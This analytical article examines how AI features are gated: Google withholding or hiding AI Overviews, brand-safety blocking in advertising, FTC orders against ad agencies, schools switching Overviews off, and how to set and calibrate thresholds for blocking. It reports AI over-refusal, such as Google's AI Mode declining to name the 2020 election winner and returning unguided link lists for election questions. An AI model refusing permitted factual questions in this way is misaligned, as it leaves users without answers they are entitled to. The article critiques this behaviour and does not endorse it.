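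They then compared the categories and concluded that the rate of Overviews and the share of supported claims are "largely independent". The correlation was 0.313 (p = 0.192), meaning that if there were no relationship, a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, would turn up about 19% of the time. With only 19 categories, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.16 to 0.67, so the data are compatible with no relationship or with a fairly strong one.

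Some of the 19 data points are also unreliable. Beauty and fashion had five Overviews, and pets had six. Only 48% of claims in the climate category counted as supported, mainly because weather forecasts had changed by the time the researchers fetched the cited pages.

Even a correlation of zero wouldn't show that the gate ignores quality, because the researchers could check only the Overviews that Google displayed. Suppose Google blocked weak drafts in every category until the rest met the same standard. Some categories would then have more Overviews than others, but their quality would be the same.

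Health and politics had the highest shares of supported claims, at 94.8% and 93.7%. A stricter gate on those subjects could explain this, but so could better sources. A claim can also match its source and still be wrong. Agnoli and colleagues found practically no link between whether claims matched their sources and whether they were correct in the medical Overviews they studied.

### One gate, very different rates

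The measured rate depends heavily on which searches the researchers choose. This is clearest for health searches, because several teams have tested them. *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) ran the same 12,000 searches, drawn from collections of real queries, in 2024 and 2025 across 243 countries. *Who Anchors AI Overviews in Health?* (Zha and Chang, 2026) compared Google with Baidu, China's largest search engine.

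| Study | Date | Health searches | Share with an Overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | March–April 2026 | Trending searches | 26.6% |
| Zha and Chang | May 2026 | Traditional Chinese medicine | About 42% |
| Aral and colleagues | 2025 | Real queries, worldwide | 58% |
| *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* | April 2025 | Questions on baby care and pregnancy | 84% |
| Zha and Chang | May 2026 | Common conditions | About 90% |
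| Agnoli and colleagues | September 2026 | Long, detailed questions | 96.4% |

The dates and countries differ, but differences in the searches probably account for much of the spread in rates. Shopping searches are an example from outside health. In *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026), Google produced Overviews for 97.0% of the 499 English queries, and for at least 90% in every topic, including shopping. Xu and colleagues found a rate of 14.6% for trending shopping searches.

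Aral and colleagues repeated identical searches, so changes in what people type can't explain their results. In the US, the share of these searches with an Overview rose from 42% in 2024 to 67% in 2025.

In 2024, in the seven countries that had Overviews, 51% of health searches got one, but only 1% of Covid searches did. A year later, the worldwide rates were 66% for Covid and 58% for health in general. The size of the earlier gap and its disappearance strongly suggest that Google specifically blocked Overviews for Covid and later lifted the block. Such a block wasn't a hurried response to the start of the pandemic, because Google launched Overviews in May 2024, a year after the World Health Organization declared the Covid emergency over.

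Aral and colleagues connect the change to US politics. The Biden administration had pressed platforms to limit Covid misinformation, and Donald Trump signed an order against that policy on the first day of his second term. Aral and colleagues write that Overviews on Covid jumped "almost overnight", but two rounds of searches in successive years can't show how quickly the change came. Google may instead have lifted the block because its model had improved or because the subject had become less contentious.

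Zha and Chang found that Google summarized health queries steadily less often as the subjects became more sensitive, from common conditions through controversial and legally variable topics to traditional Chinese medicine. Baidu summarized traditional Chinese medicine more often than Google did. Both engines received the same health queries, so wording alone can't explain the difference. Google may treat the subject as sensitive, or it may find fewer pages it considers reliable, while Baidu can draw on a large Chinese literature on it.

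### Answers that Google wrote and then hid

Most of these studies record only whether an Overview appeared. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* also examined the code of the results pages. An Overview was visible for 1,272 of its 1,508 questions. For another 157, the code contained an Overview that the page didn't display. Some of these pages had a banner saying no Overview was available, and others had nothing in the Overview's place.

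| | Visible Overviews | Hidden Overviews |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 1,272 | 157 |
| Low relevance to the question | About 1% | 16% |
| Consistent with the featured snippet, when the page had both | 67% | 31% |

These percentages mean that Google hid about 25 irrelevant drafts and displayed about 10. If the gate were meant to catch only irrelevant drafts, its recall would be roughly 70% and its precision only 16%. Google probably had other reasons for hiding drafts, so the low precision doesn't mean that hiding the rest was a mistake. The researchers noticed that hidden drafts often contained anti-abortion or anti-vaccination material. They didn't check whether the drafts were medically correct, and when a draft contradicts a featured snippet, the snippet may be the wrong one.

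A gate placed after generation can catch a draft that fails to answer the question, which no check on the query can do. Here, about one in nine of the Overviews found in the page code were wasted drafts, and Google may have discarded others before they reached the browser.

To save time, Google could check the query while the model is writing and hide the draft if the query fails, so a hidden draft doesn't prove that the gate assessed the draft. A query check could also explain the abortion and vaccination material, because it might block questions on those subjects whatever the draft said. The high share of irrelevant drafts suggests that the gate did check the drafts, unless sensitive questions also happened to produce worse ones.

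Small changes in wording also affected whether an Overview appeared. The researchers wrote neutral, positive and negative versions of the same yes-or-no questions, such as whether infants can have juice, whether juice is safe for them and whether it is unsafe. A visible Overview appeared for about 86% of the neutral and negative versions and 76% of the positive ones.

### Restricting the sources

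Google can also show an Overview but limit the pages it may use. It bars Overviews from citing sexually explicit Reddit forums, although its ordinary results can still link to them. Zhang, Cui and Zhang (2026), in *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem*, tested this on April 2, 2026, by typing the titles of 1,000 Reddit posts into Google by hand. They got Overviews for 57.0% of the 500 titles from ordinary forums and 38.0% of the 500 from explicit ones. None of the 190 Overviews for titles from explicit forums cited explicit Reddit content, so the true failure rate for titles like these is probably below about 1.6%.

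The 38.0% isn't a miss rate, because many explicit posts consist of a picture and a title, and the title alone often reads like an ordinary search, for which an Overview based on ordinary pages is reasonable. The gap between 57.0% and 38.0% may come from a gate on the query or from differences between the titles. The test is therefore good evidence that the source restriction works, but weak evidence about how Google handles explicit queries. Reddit already labels its explicit content, which probably makes this restriction easier to enforce than a general rule about reliable sources.

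Google's higher standard for medical sources was less evident in September 2026. Agnoli and colleagues found that 9.4% of the Overviews in their sample cited no source, not counting links to videos. The share was 17.6% for high-risk questions and 6.4% for low-risk ones, the opposite of what a stricter rule for dangerous subjects should produce. Long questions account for much of the gap. Among single questions of up to 44 words, the shares were 7.5% for high-risk questions and 4.3% for low-risk ones.

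The uncited Overviews did about as well as the cited ones on the physicians' criteria for accuracy and completeness, so it isn't clear that a gate blocking every Overview without a source would have helped.

### Blocks that failed in public

Google's first block on AI Overviews for the liver-test searches in January 2026 had the same weakness as a keyword list, because people could get around it by rewording the question. Google says it looks for fixes that help a broad range of similar searches. It may have been working on one in the hours before the reworded searches also stopped producing Overviews.

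Google's handling of elections seems to have had the opposite problem. States United's *AI and Elections* tested how Google's AI and ChatGPT answered voters' questions in several US states. From about February 2, 2026, Google's AI began returning lists of links instead of written answers, apparently more often for election questions than for other questions. The lists gave no guidance and didn't consistently send people to official state sources.

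When States United asked Google's AI about the change, the AI's answer mentioned improving accuracy and making AI search more profitable. This is poor evidence of Google's motives, because a chatbot normally has no inside information about why its maker changed a product.

A much more public failure came a week before the November 2026 midterm elections, when people noticed that AI Mode wouldn't say who had won the 2020 presidential election. It named Donald Trump as the winner in 2016 and 2024, but for 2020 it told people to consult the official results from the Federal Election Commission (Bickerton, 2026, *Google responds to its AI refusing to say who won 2020 election*). Google blamed a "technology gap", and the problem appeared to be fixed by October 29.

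Journalists' tests narrow down the cause. Katz (2026), in *Google's AI Mode Won't Say Who Won 2020 Election, but Gemini Will*, reported in TheWrap that Google's Gemini app correctly named Joe Biden. Molloy (2026), in *Why Wouldn’t Google’s AI Mode Say Who Won the 2020 Election?*, describes two tests of AI Mode from other countries:

- Ars Technica got straight answers through connections in Taiwan, Russia, France and Canada.
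- Sarah Fielding of Fast Company, who was in Britain, got Biden's name until she switched to a US connection.

Google's systems clearly had the answer, so something specific to AI Mode in the US blocked it. A rule about US elections is a plausible cause, since AI Mode had also declined to say whether Senator Lisa Murkowski was up for reelection, which she isn't until 2028. But such a rule alone doesn't explain why AI Mode answered for 2016 and 2024. Perhaps the system treated the 2020 result as sensitive because Trump and others have disputed it. That would be a context error, because false claims about a result don't make it uncertain.

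Some people suspected political favoritism. An editorial writer at The Philadelphia Inquirer asked whether Gemini was trying to win a Republican primary. The tests can't rule out favoritism, and as Molloy points out, nobody outside Google can check the company's explanation. It also isn't certain that a gate was responsible, since the reply may have been standard text shown after a block, or the model itself may have declined because of its instructions.

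Apple used a much broader block. In December 2024, the BBC complained that Apple's AI summaries of phone notifications had turned a BBC news alert into a false report that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing UnitedHealthcare's chief executive, had shot himself. In January 2025, Apple suspended the summaries for all news and entertainment apps. The block depended only on the type of app, so it stopped accurate summaries along with false ones. The fallback was good, though, because users saw the publisher's own alert instead.

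The summaries returned later in 2025 with iOS 26, the next major version of the iPhone's software. Users could choose whether to turn them on for news, and Apple warned that a summary might change the meaning of a headline. Apple had in effect replaced the gate with a warning and a user setting. The warning suggests that the company didn't consider the problem solved.

### Bad answers that got through

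Google's AI search also under-blocks. Axios' *Google's AI search fails child-safety tests* (2026) covers a report by Common Sense, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families. The testers found that Google's AI features missed or mishandled signs of suicidal thoughts, eating disorders and psychosis. Google only sometimes caught prompts that clearly called for a referral to crisis support. Google says AI Mode should rely on Search's older systems for detecting people at risk in such cases. The failures matter more because parents and schools can't turn these features off.

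Agnoli and colleagues found a better result for medical emergencies. Of 413 Overviews on questions that called for an emergency referral, 94.9% directed the person to care with appropriate urgency. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because someone who describes chest pain is open about what is wrong, while a teenager in a mental health crisis may only hint at it.

Factual errors about elections also get through. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that the company Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections had a factual error, and 90% had a factual error, bias or poorly chosen sources.

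Blocking all election questions would prevent these errors, but it would also remove the answers with no factual mistakes, which made up about 64% of the election answers in Forum AI's test. Most of those answers did fall short in some other way. For questions about how to vote, a link to the right election office could make up for much of the loss, but the lists of links Google gave States United didn't consistently direct people to official sources.

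## Who pays for each kind of error, and who makes the rules?

In advertising, the company that sets the gate rarely loses money when the gate wrongly blocks a page. If a bank's ad runs beside a racist post, anyone can take a screenshot, and the bank has to explain the placement. If the bank's tools wrongly reject a newspaper article, the bank's ad runs somewhere else, and the newspaper may have to sell the space for less.

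The advertiser has fewer pages to choose from and may pay more for them, but this loss is hard to see. In a 2021 message quoted by the marketing news site PPC Land, the head of the 4As, the trade association for American advertising agencies, warned advertisers that narrowing the choice of pages also reduced their reach and hurt publishers and journalists.

These incentives favor strict gates. Whether the strictness is worthwhile depends on how much harm a bad placement does.

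### Do bad placements harm brands?

*Brands in Unsafe Places* (Grewal, Vana and Stephen, 2025) cites a 2023 survey in which 81.1% of marketing managers agreed that brand safety was a major concern. Several experiments suggest the managers have reason to worry, at least about offensive content.

Lee, Kim and Lim (2021), in *Spillover Effects of Brand Safety Violations in Social Media*, ran two experiments with ads that play before different kinds of offensive video on social media. Only participants who found the ad intrusive became more inclined to speak badly of the brand, because they blamed it for the placement and felt negative emotions. The results suggest that people may think a brand approved such a placement, or didn't bother to check it, even when it looks accidental. The experiments measured only what participants intended to say.

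Grewal and colleagues combined six experiments with data from X (formerly Twitter). Science Says, a service that summarizes marketing research, reports that the data included 6.7 million posts. They found that bad placements reduce people's trust in a brand, and that this loss of trust affects how they feel and behave toward it. The harm varied with the type of content and the brand.

Johnson, Voorhees and Khodakarami, who ran the 2023 survey of managers, also found harm. Marketing Dive describes what appear to be their results, in which consumers said that even mildly negative content near an ad could put them off the brand. This evidence is fairly weak, because asking people about a placement draws their attention to something they might otherwise have ignored.

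A laboratory experiment by Bellman, Abdelmoety and colleagues (2018), reported in *Brand safety*, found no loss from showing people ads before violent, sexual or extremist videos. Grewal and colleagues describe the results as null, even though the experiment used measures from earlier studies in which the content of television programs had affected the ads. The ads ended before viewers had seen anything upsetting, but timing alone is unlikely to explain the result, because Lee and colleagues found harm from ads that also played before videos.

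The largest reported effects come from companies with an interest in the result. CHEQ, Magna and IPG Media Lab's *The Brand Safety Effect* (2018) reports a "2X decline" in people's intention to buy and a "4.5X decline" in their feeling that the brand cares about them. CHEQ sells protection against ads appearing beside unsafe content, and Magna and IPG Media Lab belonged to IPG, a large agency group. The ratios are also hard to interpret without the underlying percentages. A fall from 45% to 10% and a fall from 9% to 2% are both 4.5-fold, but the first affects far more people.

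So offensive content probably does harm brands in some settings, though nobody has a reliable figure for the typical damage.

### Hard news and offensive content

A newspaper's report on a war or a murder is upsetting, but not offensive in the way a racist post is. The best-known tests of ads placed next to hard news come from Stagwell, the marketing group whose chief executive repeated CHEQ's estimate of publishers' losses.

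Stagwell surveyed 49,990 US adults in March and April 2024. HarrisX's *The Future of News* reports that ads beside stories considered "not brand safe" performed about as well as ads beside "brand safe" ones. A British version tested six brands' ads beside eight kinds of news, including crime, the Middle East, sports and entertainment. The Media Leader's *Advertising adjacent to quality news content is brand-safe regardless of topic* reports an overall difference in ad performance of less than three percentage points.

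Stagwell paid for this research, and one of its own companies, HarrisX, carried it out. HarrisX says Stagwell launched the project to "debunk" advertisers' assumptions about news. The results may still be right, but an independent team should repeat the study.

The large US sample may also make readers too confident in the results. Its margin of error of 0.44 percentage points applies to the whole sample, but a comparison between two story topics uses only some of the participants. If 1,000 people saw an ad beside a crime story and another 1,000 saw it beside a sports story, the margin of error on the difference would be about 4 points. A gap of under three points could still matter. If an ad normally raised the intention to buy by five points, losing three would remove more than half of its effect.

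Older research on ads beside news is mixed. In Digiday's *Advertisers often avoid hard news*, the head of the Advertising Research Foundation says these ads tend to do well because readers pay close attention. In one study of television coverage of the Iraq War, supporters of the war remembered the ads better than opponents did. Other studies found that news can put people in a bad mood, which could affect how they see the advertiser.

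It also matters which ad appears beside which subject. Grewal and colleagues cite evidence that people think less of a brand when a car ad appears beside videos of a crash, or when any ad appears beside content about a school shooting. They also expected a scientific post on the harm from smoking to hurt an ad beside it less than a young person's post glorifying smoking would.

These studies don't capture everything advertisers fear, because news of a bad placement can reach people who never saw the page. In November 2023, the campaign group Media Matters reported that ads for Apple, IBM, Oracle and other brands had appeared next to pro-Nazi posts on X. Far more people must have read about those ads than saw them on X. Grewal and colleagues studied both people who come across such an incident and people who only hear about it. An advertiser can reasonably pay to avoid even a small chance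 of such publicity. But a screenshot of a bank's ad beside a careful report from a war zone is unlikely to cause a scandal, so this fear doesn't justify avoiding hard news in general.

### When an AI feature makes the mistake

A search company faces some of the same incentives. Anyone can screenshot and share a wrong answer, but few people notice a missing one. Exceptions include the missing AI Mode answer about who won the 2020 election and the missing Overview on Donald Trump and dementia, where people could compare the blocked search with a nearly identical one that worked. Most blocked searches have no such comparison.

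An ad beside a hateful page mainly harms the brand, which chose the settings, while a wrong medical summary mainly harms the person who relies on it. Google suffers only if somebody recognizes the mistake and publicizes it, and often nobody will, because people ask questions when they don't know the answer. Agnoli and colleagues needed physicians' criteria to find false and harmful claims in Overviews. A company that considered only harm to itself would therefore block embarrassing subjects too readily and do too little about errors that users can't spot.

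The consequences of a wrong block also differ. The user loses the summary but usually keeps the ordinary results. Xu and colleagues cite a randomized field experiment by Agarwal and Sen, who found that Overviews didn't make users any more satisfied with their searches. This suggests that the typical user loses little when an Overview is missing, though some blocks may still do harm, since an average can hide searches where the summary helped a lot. Satisfaction also can't measure accuracy if users don't notice errors.

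Publishers may even gain from a block. In the same experiment, Overviews reduced clicks to websites by 38% and increased searches that ended without a click by 33%. If the 38% applies to searches that would otherwise show an Overview, blocking the Overview would raise clicks on those searches from 62 to 100, an increase of about 61%.

In the March 2025 browsing data in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, users clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits to pages with an Overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. Part of this 47% drop may arise because Overviews mostly appear for questions, which a short answer can often settle. The experiment avoids this problem by randomly assigning people to see Overviews or not.

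Other evidence also suggests that publishers lose traffic. Xu and colleagues cite a study that estimates Overviews reduced traffic to English Wikipedia articles by about 15%. In a survey by the trade association Digital Content Next, the median publisher's traffic from Google Search was 10% lower over eight weeks in mid-2025 than a year earlier. Some small sites blame Overviews for much larger losses. The music site Stereogum says it lost 70% of its advertising revenue, though a single site's traffic can fall for several reasons.

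These lost clicks cost publishers money because at least 50.6% of the pages that Overviews cited in Xu and colleagues' sample carried display ads. Google's sponsored results still appeared on results pages with Overviews, sometimes above the Overview.

Some sites lose visibility when an Overview is blocked. Of the websites that Overviews cited, 29.8% didn't appear on the first page of ordinary results, so most users would never see them without the Overview. But these sites would lose little traffic, since only 1% of visits to a page with an Overview led to a click on a cited source.

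| | Ad on a news page | AI Overview |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the gate | The advertiser, often with an agency and a verification company | Google |
| Who pays for a miss | The brand, mostly if people notice | The user, and Google if the mistake becomes public |
| Who pays for a wrong block | The publisher, through a lower price for the space | The user, who still gets the fallback |
| What publishers want | Fewer blocks | Often more blocks |

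The comparison with advertising fails on an important point, because over-blocking by AI features could go unmeasured for much longer. Much of the evidence of over-blocking in advertising exists because newspapers lost money and had a reason to count the blocks. Publishers have no such reason to count missing Overviews, and they may benefit from a block whether or not it was correct. The users who lose out are scattered, and most don't know that a gate stopped anything.

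If one advertiser rejects a page, another can buy the space, but if Google withholds an Overview, no competitor's summary replaces it on the page. The user can still ask a chatbot.

### How the industry wrote a common rule

Each advertiser chooses its own limits, but the industry also tried to agree on a minimum, called the brand safety "floor". In April 2018, the six largest agency groups (WPP, Publicis, Omnicom, IPG, Dentsu and Havas) formed the Advertiser Protection Bureau within the 4As. The bureau published the first such floor that September, along with a framework for sensitive content above it.

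The World Federation of Advertisers, an international trade association, launched the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM) in June 2019. All six agency groups joined, and GARM issued its own version of the floor in September 2020.

With a shared floor, a platform can build one set of controls instead of a separate set for every agency, and an advertiser can more easily compare what different platforms offer. A manager at GroupM, WPP's media-buying business, said at the time that brand safety needed a universal understanding of what was never appropriate. But Smith and colleagues found that Integral Ad Science and DoubleVerify often rated the same article differently, even though both built products around GARM's framework.

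The most contentious category was misinformation, which GARM added in June 2022, because people often disagree about whether a political article is misleading, while they can usually agree on whether a page contains pornography. According to the US government's later complaint, the head of GARM suggested in 2021 that the definition should include willfully misleading content, and gave the conservative site Breitbart as an example.

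In July 2024, staff of the House Judiciary Committee reported that GARM's coordination was probably illegal. On August 6, X sued GARM's parent, the World Federation of Advertisers, and several advertisers over an alleged boycott. GARM closed three days later. The defendants replied that companies have the right to decide where their ads run. A federal judge dismissed the suit in 2026, and X appealed. In July 2026, X settled with the federation, which promised not to restart GARM or anything similar. The appeal continues against the other companies, according to TechSpot's *X settles with advertising group after accusing it of coordinating a boycott* (2026).

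### The case against the agencies

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and eight states sued WPP, Publicis and Dentsu on April 15, 2026. The FTC alleged that the agencies had stopped competing on brand safety and imposed common standards that deprived disfavored political viewpoints of advertising. All three settled the same day, and a court later approved the orders. Omnicom and IPG had accepted a similar order in 2025 as a condition of their merger, and the FTC later took action against Havas, the sixth agency involved.

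The FTC argues that agencies would otherwise have competed to offer advertisers better and cheaper protection, tailored to each client. The six groups handled about $81 billion of the $155 billion that US advertisers spent through agencies and other media buyers in 2023, or 52%, so a joint decision could seriously hurt a publisher. In one message quoted in the complaint, a GroupM executive described GARM as a place where agencies could leave their competitive relationships "at the door".

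No court has tested these allegations at trial. WPP neither admitted nor denied them, and its settlement states that the agreement isn't evidence of wrongdoing. One commissioner voted for the complaint, and the other recused himself. The complaint says conservative publishers' ad sales fell dramatically while GARM was developing its misinformation category, but the timing doesn't prove that the category caused the decline.

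*The FTC's Consent Order in the Omnicom Ad Agency Merger*, by the advocacy group Public Knowledge, criticizes the earlier order on different grounds, arguing that the FTC concentrated on supposed boycotts and ignored the merger's more likely effects on competition.

### What the orders forbid

The details are in the FTC's *Final Order and Stipulated Permanent Injunction as to GroupM Worldwide LLC* (2026), which binds WPP's media-buying business. The FTC says the other agencies' orders are similar.

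Much of the order depends on a list of forbidden grounds, which it calls "Covered Bases":

- political or ideological viewpoints, including judgments about whether news is true, such as the label "misinformation";
- whether a publisher follows journalistic standards that a third party has set;
- commitment to diversity, equity and inclusion.

For ten years, WPP may not do any of the following in the US:

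- agree with another agency to restrict business with a publisher over its news or its political and social commentary;
- agree with any third party to direct advertisers' money on the forbidden grounds, or to turn down an advertiser or its choice of publisher on those grounds;
- use lists of approved or excluded publishers based on those grounds to decide where clients' ads run;
- offer one client's list of this kind to another client.

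A large exception lets WPP use any list, including one based on political views, if an advertiser expressly tells it to. The FTC likewise stressed, when it announced the earlier Omnicom order, that individual advertisers could still choose where to advertise.

If a drug company tells WPP to avoid sites with many false articles about vaccines, WPP may do so, but it cannot make this the default for all its clients. WPP can still decide on its own to avoid sites with malware or graphic injuries, because neither is a forbidden reason for avoiding a site. But if WPP and Publicis agreed to keep ads off news reports with graphic injuries, they would probably violate the first rule, which covers agreements about news whatever the reason.

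Hate speech is a harder case because the order exempts fraudulent content from the forbidden grounds but doesn't mention hate speech. If an agency excludes a white supremacist site by default, the agency could say it objects to abuse, and the site could say the agency objects to its political viewpoint. The order doesn't clearly settle which description applies.

WPP must also pay for a monitor, normally for five years, and report to the FTC every year. The reports must state how often each publisher appears on clients' exclusion lists based on political ideology. This information about blocking could be useful, but the order doesn't require anyone to publish it.

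### Could there still be a common standard?

Smith and colleagues' results give researchers who want common standards a strong argument, because the companies often disagreed even within a shared category. When every company defines "violence" differently, publishers can't easily correct a rating, and advertisers can't easily tell which tool is better.

Academics and verification companies could create a technical standard by agreeing on definitions and a public set of rated pages, then publishing each tool's error rates. Advertisers would still choose what to avoid. WPP's order doesn't appear to forbid this, and it lets WPP keep working with technology companies that have their own policies. Better information about error rates should also help companies compete, which the FTC says it wants.

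The orders rule out the older model, in which agencies jointly decided which news should lose advertising. They may also discourage joint technical projects. The FTC announced that the orders would stop agreements setting "common brand safety standards", which sounds broader than the text of the order. A cautious company lawyer might advise against any joint project, especially one that had to define misinformation. GARM has closed permanently, so someone else would also have to organize the work.

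### NewsGuard's lawsuit

NewsGuard rates the reliability of news sites and licenses lists to advertisers that want to avoid low-rated ones. Its product closely matches the second forbidden ground, standards set by a third party.

In May 2025, the FTC demanded NewsGuard's records, including those on its methods and its communications since 2018. NewsGuard handed over more than 41,000 pages, objected to the rest and sued in February 2026, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*. NewsGuard (2026) argues in its complaint that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson is using federal power to punish a news organization for its views. It asked the court to block the demand and the part of the Omnicom order that affects its business.

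NewsGuard says its ratings are nonpartisan and follow published criteria, and points out that publishers from across the political spectrum have attacked it. The left-leaning site Consortium News, for example, sued over a low rating, and a judge dismissed the case in 2025. NewsGuard's page about these disputes adds that the company publishes information and doesn't block anyone. That is true, although advertisers buy its ratings partly to block sites.

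Ferguson had accused NewsGuard of leading boycotts of conservative media. When NewsGuard asked the FTC to cancel the demand, the agency refused and denied retaliating. It argued that NewsGuard had not shown an action serious enough to deter an ordinary person from speaking, or a link between its journalism and the demand.

The FTC dropped the demand in April 2026, saying that its settlements with the agencies had resolved the issue. MediaPost reports in *FTC Withdraws Demand For Information From NewsGuard* that NewsGuard planned to keep challenging the Omnicom condition. The R Street Institute welcomes the withdrawal in *A First Amendment Win* but notes that the restrictions on the agencies remain.

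Judge Dabney Friedrich refused to suspend the Omnicom condition while the case continued, because NewsGuard hadn't shown irreparable harm. That ruling didn't decide whether the FTC had acted lawfully. NewsGuard's lawyer argued its appeal before the federal appeals court in Washington on October 6, 2026, according to MediaPost's *NewsGuard Presses Bid To Block FTC From Enforcing Omnicom-IPG Merger Condition* (2026). Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reports that the appeals judges also asked about harm.

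The harm is hard to measure because of the exception for advertisers' instructions. A brand that wants NewsGuard's ratings can still tell its agency to use them. But if most brands accept their agency's defaults, NewsGuard could lose many sales without any brand having rejected its product.

In a similar case, however, another federal judge blocked the FTC's demand for Media Matters' records, finding that the agency had probably acted in retaliation for the group's report about ads on X. The FTC appealed.

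### Who can switch off an AI Overview?

Google, not an industry body, decides which searches get AI Overviews. In late 2026 it came into conflict with schools that wanted to decide for themselves.

In September 2026, New York and Los Angeles, the two largest US school districts, announced one-year bans on students' use of generative AI. New York's ban covers students through eighth grade, and Los Angeles' covers all grades. On November 3, Google announced that it would turn off its Gemini chatbot and search tools by default for schools and let administrators turn each one on. *Google's New Rules Hand Schools Hard Choices About AI and Search* (Jiang, 2026) describes this as an on/off switch for AI.

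Google won't offer Search to schools without Overviews and AI Mode, so a school that bans AI will lose Google Search when the change takes effect, which Google expects in early 2027. Google says the plan gives schools "more choice, not less" (Rogelberg, 2026, *Schools blocking AI from student computers will now lose access*). New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, accused the company of using monopoly power to force AI into public schools.

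When Google's own gate blocks an Overview, the student still gets ordinary search results, but when a school blocks Overviews, the student gets a message that Search is unavailable. Some schools would give up many good summaries to block every Overview, but having to give up the search engine as well is a much greater loss.

Google's vice president for education, Chris Phillips, explained that Search and AI are "deeply integrated". But Search can return a page without an Overview, and did so for most of the trending searches in Xu and colleagues' test. The AI that Google uses to rank results would be harder to remove, but the schools' bans concern generative AI. A more plausible obstacle is the cost of maintaining a separate version for schools. José Antonio Bowen, a consultant on classroom technology, told Fortune that combining the products surely reduces Google's costs. Jared Cooney Horvath,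 a neuroscientist and former teacher, suspected that Google wanted to push people into using AI.

The Los Angeles school district, which has half a million students, got around the policy, apparently by using another company's filter (ABC News, *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access*, 2026; Bonggolto, *LAUSD blocks Google AI Overviews for students over privacy and accuracy concerns*, 2026). Parents and activists raised the issue at a school board committee meeting on Friday, November 13, and by Monday the Overviews had disappeared from the district's devices. The district called the suspension temporary and said it wanted searches to be "age-appropriate and safe" (ABC News, 2026). Fairfax County in Virginia developed browser plug-ins to remove the Overviews.

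These filters show that someone other than Google can run a gate on its AI feature, but they may not be dependable. Xu and colleagues had trouble finding Overviews automatically because Google regularly changes the code of its results pages, and a school's filter could stop working for the same reason. A filter also can't help if Google cuts off Search for the whole school, so some districts are considering other search engines.

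The FTC's case against the agencies is little help to these schools, because it concerned an alleged agreement between competitors, and Google made its decision alone. The schools' strongest leverage may be their business with Google. Its cheap Chromebook laptops are the most widely used student computers in the US, and some districts say they may stop using all Google products.

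## Where should the threshold be set?

The right threshold depends on how bad a miss is compared with a wrong block. Let p be the probability that a request is unfit, m the cost of a miss and b the cost of a wrong block. Letting the feature run has an expected cost of p × m. Blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × b. Blocking is cheaper when

(1 − p) × b < p × m,

which rearranges to

p > b ÷ (b + m).

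If a miss and a wrong block are equally bad, the gate should block only requests that are more than 50% likely to be unfit. If a miss is 9 times as bad as a wrong block, the threshold falls to 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, to 1%. A gate that follows this rule may block many requests that are probably fine. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives a similar example from banking, where it can be rational to refuse a large card payment even though it is most likely legitimate.

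Costs don't have to be measured in money, and Elkan mentions wasted time and the severity of an illness as examples. Elkan also shows that the threshold depends on a single number, which here is the ratio of m to b, so doubling both leaves the threshold unchanged.

Both b and m must be measured from the same baseline, and Elkan warns that people easily mix several. For a search summary, a sensible baseline is the fallback, the ordinary links. Then b is how much better a good summary would have been than the links, and m is how much worse a bad summary is than the links. Comparing a bad summary with a perfect one would exaggerate m, because blocking the bad summary only gives the user the links.

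### A million requests

Suppose a gate handles 1,000,000 requests, of which 1% are unfit. It catches 90% of the unfit requests and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It therefore blocks 58,500 requests, of which only 9,000 (15.4%) are unfit and 49,500 are acceptable. It also misses 1,000 unfit requests.

Without a gate, all 10,000 unfit requests would get through. The gate stops 9,000 of them but wrongly blocks 49,500 other requests, so it is better than no gate only if a miss is more than 5.5 times as bad as a wrong block (49,500 ÷ 9,000). This is consistent with the gate's precision. At a ratio of 5.5, the threshold in the rule is 1 ÷ 6.5, or 15.4%, which is also the share of blocks that are right.

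A gate can pass this test and still block too much, because the test averages over all its blocks. Suppose a gate blocks 50,000 requests with fairly low scores, of which only 1,500 are unfit, and 8,500 with high scores, of which 7,500 are unfit. If a miss does 10 times as much harm as a wrong block, the gate as a whole prevents more harm than it causes. But its low-scoring blocks cause 48,500 wrong blocks to prevent misses as harmful as 15,000 wrong blocks. The owner should raise the threshold and let those 50,000 requests run.

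The same calculation can be done with published error rates. In Hu's comparison of safety tests, GPT-5.4 mini wrongly flagged 9.7% of harmless items and missed 19.4% of harmful ones. At these rates, a gate on the million requests would wrongly block 96,030 and correctly block 8,060, so it would be justified only if a miss were at least about 12 times as bad as a wrong block. The true ratio may be lower, since safety tests tend to include more harmless items that look dangerous than ordinary traffic does.

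### Why the scores must be calibrated

The rule compares a probability with a threshold, so it works only if the classifier's score is a probability. A score is calibrated if it matches the share of requests that are unfit. For example, about 20% of the requests that score 0.2 should be unfit.

A gate needs accurate risk estimates as well as the right ranking of requests. In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) imagine dividing every patient's predicted cancer risk by 10. The patients stay in the same order, but a man with a 40% risk hears that it is 4% and declines a biopsy he needs.

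*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on 2,000 trivia questions. The researchers had Qwen3-14B, an open model, estimate the chance that each of its answers was right, and released only answers above a required confidence, 65% in one test and 85% in another. On average, the filter released answers to 71.0% of the questions when it used the raw scores, and 35.7% of those answers were wrong. The researchers then calibrated the scores on 500 other questions. With the same two thresholds, the filter released answers to 20.2% of the questions, and 23.0% of those answers were wrong. Calibration didn't change the order of the answers, so better ranking can't explain the improvement.

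*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) found that safety classifiers also tended to be overconfident, and that their calibration was especially poor on adversarial inputs. If nearly every score is close to 0 or 1, moving the threshold from 50% to 10% changes few decisions, even when the potential harm justifies a much stricter gate.

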